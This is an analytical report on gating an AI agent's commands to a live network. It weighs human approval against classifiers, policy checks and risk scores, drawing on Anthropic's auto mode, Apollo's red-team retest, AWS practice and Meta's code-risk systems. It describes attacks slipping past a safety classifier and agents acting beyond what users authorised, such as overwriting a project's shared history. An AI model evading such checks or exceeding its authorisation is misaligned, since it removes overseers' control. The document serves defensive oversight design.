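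Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, also tested the classifier by looking for attacks that got past it, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. In Apollo's retest, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These figures combine attacks that Anthropic had studied with a separate set that it had never had access to. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the new one would miss about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic studied. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

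### The dispute over routine approval

Brandwine argues against routine approval because reviewers start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He attributes this to the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. He compares it to a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, misses a real emergency. The research on clinicians' reminders suggests that this decline is not inevitable, but his description fits Anthropic's testers well.

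AWS's security principles still give a person the final decision on high-consequence operations, such as changing valuable live data or moving money. Amazon objects to requiring approval for routine, low-risk actions, because it says approval then becomes a reflex and shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail". Its executives talk of keeping people "on the loop" instead of in it. Marc Brooker, another AWS vice-president, explains in Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge* that this means managers decide in advance what an agent may do.

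AWS would have the customer record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record stays good for one type of operation, the customer moves that type from approval beforehand to review afterwards, and moves it back if problems appear. The example operator could collect enough evidence within a day for commands to a single zone, but would need more than 16 years for commands to all 40. AWS accepts that some limits should probably stay in place however well the agent performs, and requiring approval for commands to all 40 zones is an obvious candidate.

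Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that constant approval fails but distrusts classifiers as a replacement. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protection against planted instructions because an AI model's answers can vary. He prefers a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on files and network connections. In August, after Anthropic published its test results, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every few steps, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. He worried, among other things, that an ordinary-looking command could run a malicious software package that then does damage. Wu and colleagues' tests with hidden harm give that worry some support.

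A sandbox suits a coding agent better than the example agent, whose job is to change live routers. For the example agent, the nearest equivalents are narrow permissions and a reach cap. These limit the worst loss, and a classifier can make losses within that limit less frequent. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, combine the two by banning the most dangerous commands outright and using a classifier to screen the rest.

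Amazon sells policy checks and Anthropic sells a product with a classifier, so each has a commercial reason to prefer its own replacement for human approval. Both still want a person to decide on the most serious changes, which is more telling given those interests. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It adds that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

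### The case for keeping a person

An administrator may know things that no system has recorded. A hospital might be moving its phone lines that evening, or an engineer might have mentioned that zone 31's equipment has been unreliable. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* warns that coding agents work "with no understanding of your organization's risk". The operator can record more of this knowledge, for instance in a calendar of dates when no changes may run, but it can't record everything. Unusual circumstances matter most for commands that reach the whole network.

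A stronger reason for human approval is that changing all 40 zones means accepting a risk on behalf of 200,000 people, and someone must have the authority to accept it. Software is poor at judging whether anyone has done so. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, an instruction to fix the congestion in zone 17 does not authorise a new policy for the entire network. The operator can delegate authority in advance for small, familiar changes, as it does with standing approvals, but can't sensibly do so for a wide change that nobody has foreseen.

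Accountability is the weakest of the usual reasons for approving individual commands. Kunsman told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", but that is true in any mode. At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it was acting for. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, whether or not anyone approved the command. An approval from someone who did not read the request adds little beyond a name in the log. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

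An administrator's context and authority help only if the administrator takes the time to use them. A person who refuses one dangerous command in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, protects the 40-zone policy less than a trial in zone 17 does. The operator should therefore require human approval only for the few commands that remain above the threshold after automatic controls, and should roll those commands out zone by zone as well.

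## Testing the threshold before and after launch

The example operator's $50 threshold depends on estimates of how often commands fail, how much each failure costs and how many harmful commands the administrators refuse. Before launch, the operator can check the first two estimates against past commands. It can check the third only once the administrators have real requests to review.

### Replaying past commands

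In a replay, the operator uses the software to score past commands whose results it already knows. Six months of records from the example network would contain about 360,000 commands. If two a day were harmful, that would include about 360 harmful commands, and engineers would have to trace each incident back to the command that caused it. The software then scores every command using only the information available when that command ran. If engineers corrected the inventory after an outage, a replay with the corrected version would make the score look better than it was.

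The operator can then plot the share of all commands that each threshold would have held against the share of harmful ones. With the illustrative figures used earlier, three points on the curve are:

| Requests a day | Share of all commands held | Share of harmful commands held | Harmful commands per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3% | 80% | 27 |
| 400 | 20% | 95% | 5 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

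Raising the number of approval requests from 60 to 400 a day adds 340 reviews and holds 0.3 more harmful commands a day. Each extra harmful command held therefore requires more than 1,100 reviews, which cost about $45,000. The operator should also plot the share of losses, because this curve gives a failed access point the same weight as an outage in all 40 zones.

A replay can't show what would have happened if past reviewers had let a refused command run, or whether an administrator would have refused the commands the gate held. If the scoring model is trained on past records, the operator has to train it on earlier months and test it on later ones, because in practice it will score commands that come after its training data.

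### Trial scoring and the first zones

The next step is to run the gate in what engineers often call shadow mode, where it scores live commands and records which ones it would have held but doesn't hold them. The operator's existing controls stay in force. Shadow mode can expose problems that a replay misses, such as a slow inventory lookup or 30 of the day's 45 requests arriving within one hour.

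Trial scoring also tests the probabilities. If the software gives each of 10,000 commands a 0.5% chance of failure, about 50 should fail. If 90 fail, the scores for those commands are much too low, and a $50 threshold is in effect closer to $90.

The operator can then enforce the threshold in, say, four of its 40 zones and give the agent access only to those. The four zones should differ in equipment and traffic, and at the network's usual rate they would produce about 200 commands a day. This is the first test of the whole arrangement, including the administrators. The test shows little about commands that reach the whole network, so those should still need approval when the operator extends the gate to other zones.

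### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta has published detailed results from this kind of testing, though for code changes rather than commands to a live system. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change (a "diff" at Meta) is to cause a serious failure in a live service.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta tested the score for use during code freezes, when it restricts changes for periods such as the holiday shopping season. Meta trained models on about 855,000 changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested them on about 181,000 from July to October 2023. The test period had 305 incidents, or about one per 600 changes.

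| Share of changes held | Incidents covered by the model then in use | Incidents covered by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The best language model was trained on Meta's past code changes, and the team then trained it on examples of changes that had or hadn't caused incidents. Without this second round of training, it did worse than the simpler statistical model already in use. The fully trained model performed fairly well in another part of the company, where holding 10% of changes covered 39% of 160 incidents. Abreu and colleagues warn that the models may get worse over time and need retraining.

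Meta held the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers were available for repairs, and the riskiest 50% when an outage would affect users most. The example operator could similarly lower its threshold on nights when nobody can drive to a broken router.

More recently, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, give the example of flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents. They do not describe the test behind that figure, and Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, still cite the older result of just over 40%. Even at 60%, most flagged changes would be safe. Liu and colleagues say about two in 1,000 changes cause outages, so flagging 1,000 of 10,000 changes would catch about 12 harmful ones and produce about 988 false alarms.

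Meta's results suggest that the curve assumed for the example network is optimistic. If the network's scores worked only as well as the 2024 language model's, the 5% of commands held for approval would include 26% of the harmful ones. Administrators would receive 100 requests a day, more than they can handle. Even if they still caught 80% of the harmful commands they reviewed, they would stop only about 21% of all harmful commands. A score based on expected loss might cover a larger share of losses, since the operator can count a command's reach more reliably than it can predict failure.

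### How Meta set its thresholds

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to choose which changes to hold. Meta had previously asked experts to list risky parts of the code. In a replay, using those lists held 27.3% of changes and covered 38% of incidents, not much better than picking changes at random. At the same workload, a model that scored individual files covered 56% of incidents, and one that scored whole changes covered 60.8%. Experts may know which systems are important without being able to predict which changes will fail, so a list of commands that are always held works best for those with serious consequences.

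To set a threshold, the team scored three to six months of past changes and chose the score that would have held the desired share for human approval. To hold 20% of changes, for example, it would use the 80th percentile. Engineers and managers chose the share after comparing the review workload with the incidents that review would have covered.

Meta used the system at weekends before its first major test, which lasted three days in July 2023. The system held 26% of changes during the test, but about a third of those went ahead after their authors selected an approved reason. Meta had no incidents over the three days, despite record traffic. The following winter, the system held 16% of changes, and incidents fell by 52% from the previous winter even though engineers made 42% more changes. These results are encouraging, but other things may have changed between the two winters, and three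 days without an incident could easily be luck.

A randomised trial gives better evidence about the effect of review. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (2026), randomly divided 15,794 of Meta's riskiest code changes between the usual review and a stricter one, which added a recommended reviewer and a warning that the code's author could bypass by giving a reason. Under the stricter review, code authors abandoned 13% more changes, and the share of changes with a final score below the high-risk cut-off rose by 9.6%. Processing time rose by only 0.45%. Reviewers did not reject significantly more changes, so the effect seems to have come mainly from code authors reconsidering their work.

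The trial's reported results do not show whether incidents fell, and a lower score does not prove that a change is safer. If the 2024 results still applied, each half of the trial would have had about 70 incidents, so only a fall of about a third or more would have been distinguishable from chance. The example operator could run a similar trial on commands that score between $40 and $60, holding a random half for approval. The trial would cost little because holding a command and letting it run have similar expected costs near the break-even threshold. The operator should not include commands on the always-held list.

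### RADAR

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is a 2026 Meta system that lets some code changes skip human review. Meta built it because AI tools had increased the number of changes beyond what engineers could keep up with reviewing. To skip human review, a change generally has to pass fixed rules, a risk-score cut-off and a review by a language model.

The cut-off depends on who or what made the change. Adams and colleagues report these settings:

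| Source of the change | Changes that can pass the risk-score check |
|---|---|
| AI agent using instructions with a good safety record | Safest 50% |
| Other AI agents and bots | Safest 20% |
| Human engineer | Safest 5% by default |

Meta treats human engineers more strictly than its agents, which is the reverse of the sign-off rule that the Financial Times reported at Amazon. This makes sense because Meta's agents mostly do narrow, repetitive jobs such as removing unused code. Each organisation within Meta can change the settings, and one effectively ignores the score for bots' changes and relies on the language model's review.

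The agents follow written instructions called runbooks, each for one kind of job. To qualify, a runbook needs 60 days with no incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people and a minimum number of completed changes. Meta also caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on its record. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. Approved changes wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them. Meta can also pause automation for any use that causes trouble.

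Sixty days without an incident is much stronger evidence of safety for a busy runbook than for a quiet one. A runbook that makes 10 changes a day makes 600 in that time. If its changes were as risky as the average at Meta, about two incidents per 1,000 changes, it would still have a 30% chance of causing none. A runbook that makes 2,000 changes a day would make 120,000 over the same period. Meta's minimum number of changes addresses this difference, but Adams and colleagues do not give the number.

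Meta later relaxed one RADAR cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. The changes it put into use caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them at one-third the rate.

Those comparisons do not show that RADAR made the changes safer, because RADAR selected changes that were already low-risk. In the 2024 test, before RADAR existed, the safer half of changes accounted for 11.5% of incidents, about one-eighth as many as the riskier half. RADAR's other rules probably select even safer changes. Adams and colleagues say that their figures are not a causal estimate.

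Adams and colleagues also conclude that relaxing the cut-off did not reduce safety, but their published figures give only limited support for this. The best evidence would be the incident rate among changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which became eligible only after the cut-off was relaxed. The paper reports one rate for all RADAR changes, so a problem in the new group could be hard to see among the safer changes that were already eligible.

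Even with the relaxed cut-off, people must review half of those changes. The example operator can review only 3% of its agent's commands, so RADAR's record cannot show that letting the other 97% run is safe.

### Amazon Prime Video's study

Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, blocks all code changes around major live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could pick out risky changes, using 2,980 past changes, of which 149 had caused incidents. The best-balanced model flagged about 4% of all changes. These included 79% of the harmful changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were harmful.

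Prime Video's test was very different from Meta's, which may partly explain why its results look far better. Harmful changes made up 5% of Prime Video's data, about 30 times their share in Meta's 2024 test. The team also focused on the 40 software packages linked to the most incident-causing changes. It tested the model on randomly chosen groups of changes instead of splitting them by date, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on.

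On the example network, a larger share of the same model's flags would be false alarms because harmful commands are rarer there. The model wrongly flagged about 0.3% of safe changes. At that rate, the operator would get about seven false alarms and 1.6 harmful commands to review a day, so about one request in five would be for a harmful command. Administrators could easily handle that many requests if the model worked as well on network commands.

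Kurup and colleagues flagged any change that their model scored at 0.2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this cut-off because it gave the best balance between finding harmful changes and avoiding false alarms. But they write that missing a harmful change is worse than flagging a safe one, so a cut-off that gave more weight to missed changes might have been lower. They intend the model to send changes to people for review instead of blocking them. They had planned trial scoring during live events but had not yet done it.

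### From code changes to live commands

Code changes at Meta go through automated tests and gradual release before they reach all users, but a command to a router can take effect at once. A threshold that is safe with those protections may be far too loose for commands that lack them.

Live commands also resemble configuration changes more than code changes. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), configuration changes are another large source of incidents at the company. Meta predicts their risk with separate models, which are at an earlier stage than the Diff Risk Score. Some information that helps predict the risk of code changes, such as automated test coverage, has no direct equivalent for a routing command. Past incidents on the same equipment might still help.

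Meta investigates each incident, so it can also trace incidents to individual code changes. An operator without such records would treat some harmful commands as safe in its replay. Records from human engineers may be a poor guide to an AI agent's commands, and a new version of the agent may behave differently from the last. The operator should therefore repeat the replay and trial scoring after each major upgrade to the agent.

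Another weakness of percentile cut-offs is that, if the operator recalculates them every day, the gate will hold the same number of commands even if the agent becomes ten times more likely to make mistakes. A fixed dollar threshold would hold more, provided the scores reflect the change. Percentiles are useful for predicting workload, but the operator needs a dollar threshold to decide which commands are safe to run.

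### Test commands

After launch, the best direct way for the operator to measure the catch rate is to add test commands to the review queue. These are requests that look harmful but cannot run. Anthropic used this method with its 1,053 testers, and the mammogram study did much the same with radiologists.

An engineer who does not review commands could create test commands by copying real requests and adding a fault to each, such as the wrong target zones or a backup link that is already down. The tests should vary in difficulty and arrive throughout the shift, including after many harmless requests. The gate must have no way to send a test command to a router, even if every administrator approves it. Administrators should know that the operator uses test commands but not when they will appear, and each should learn the result right after deciding. The operator should suspend the tests during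 emergencies.

At one test a day, the example operator would have 30 results in a month. If administrators catch 24, their measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The break-even threshold could therefore be from about $44 to $63. Narrowing the catch-rate interval to five percentage points either way would take about 250 tests, or more than eight months. For one administrator who catches 12 of 15, the interval is wider, from about 55% to 93%. A month of tests can show a large drop in the catch rate, but not a slight difference between the two administrators.

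Test commands can also make administrators look better at catching harmful commands than they are. On the example network, 1.6 of 60 daily requests are real harmful commands, so adding one test a day makes problems less rare, which may improve attention. A test with an obvious fault is also easier to spot than the fault behind Google's June 2025 outage. The operator should treat the test result as an estimate for the kinds of fault it tested. It also needs to check some refused commands on a test network to see how many were safe.

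### Other checks after launch

Most harmful commands that the score misses will be among the 1,940 or so that run unreviewed each day. Random sampling will rarely find them. If 0.4 of those commands are harmful on an average day, an engineer who checks five a day would find one about every two and a half years. Tracing every incident to its cause and examining commands that scored just below the threshold is a better approach.

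Random samples are still useful for finding errors in the scores. If an engineer checks 150 commands in a month and finds three whose reach was scored too low, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 6%. At 2%, about 39 commands a day would run with their reach understated, even if none had yet caused an outage.

Decision times can reveal rushed reviews. If the typical time for a network-wide command falls from eight minutes to one, administrators may have become careless, or the agent may be sending a familiar type of change. Refusal rates can also help. Administrators who catch 80% of unsafe commands and refuse 5% of safe ones would refuse about 7% of requests. If the refusal rate falls to 1%, either the agent has improved or the administrators have stopped reading, and test commands can help show which.

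Requests that expire unread are a clearer sign that the agent is sending too many requests or sending them at the wrong time. The gate should record how many expired requests the agent resubmits, since those add to the queue.

Near misses provide evidence faster than outages do. If monitoring stops 90% of faulty changes in the first zone of a staged rollout, the operator will have about nine near misses to study for each fault that reaches the rest of the network. The operator should also count automatic rollbacks and approvals that administrators withdraw before the command runs.

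Administrators' complaints can reveal faults that do not show up in these numbers. Liu and colleagues report that when Meta tried highlighting the parts of a code change that seemed riskiest, 48 of the 55 responses were negative. Feedback from such a small, self-selected group cannot establish how well highlighting works, but the comments identified specific problems, such as highlighting in automatically generated code.

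### Changing the threshold

Different findings call for different responses, and many of them do not involve moving the threshold:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Commands just below the threshold do more harm than predicted | Lower the threshold until engineers correct the scores |
| Reviews cost less than expected and administrators have spare time | Lower the threshold |
| Reviews or mistaken refusals cost more than expected | Raise the threshold if better requests do not solve the problem |
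| One type of command proves safer than its score | Reduce the score for that type only |
| Administrators miss more test commands as requests increase | Slow the agent or narrow its commands first |
| Requests expire unread | Slow the agent or add reviewers |
| There are no incidents for a month | Leave the threshold alone |

Operator overload can justify a higher threshold if replays and test commands together show that the operator would stop more harmful commands with fewer requests to review. Slowing the agent would be even safer.

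Before raising the threshold, the operator should replay the past commands that would no longer need approval. For example, 1,800 of them might have scored between $50 and $60 without causing harm. Their failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 600. If a failure would cost $40,000, the expected loss could be as high as $67 per command, so this record would not justify raising the threshold to $60.

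Lowering the threshold should be easier than raising it. Any administrator should be able to lower it or pause the agent immediately, but lowering it without slowing the agent could overload the approval queue. Raising it should require approval from two people who are as independent as the approvers of a command, including someone responsible for the services at risk. They should record the evidence, try the new threshold in a few zones, and set a date for restoring the old one unless they renew the change. Raising the threshold should stay on the list of actions the agent may never take.

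### Why a quiet period is weak evidence

After 15 days in four trial zones, the example operator might have seen 3,000 commands and no incidents. By the 3/n rule, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, even if the commands were independent. If only 30 of them were routing changes, as many as one routing change in ten could be harmful.

A month without a network-wide outage is not much better evidence that review works. Suppose the agent sends five commands a day to all 40 zones, each with a 0.5% chance of causing such an outage. Without any review, the operator would have a 47% chance of getting through 30 days without one. If administrators caught 80% of faulty commands, the chance would be 86%, which is less than twice as high.

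The approval requirement may also be why a month passed without incidents. If administrators refused four faulty commands that month, raising the threshold could let the next one run without approval. The operator should look at those refusals, the near misses and the test results before deciding that fewer commands need approval.
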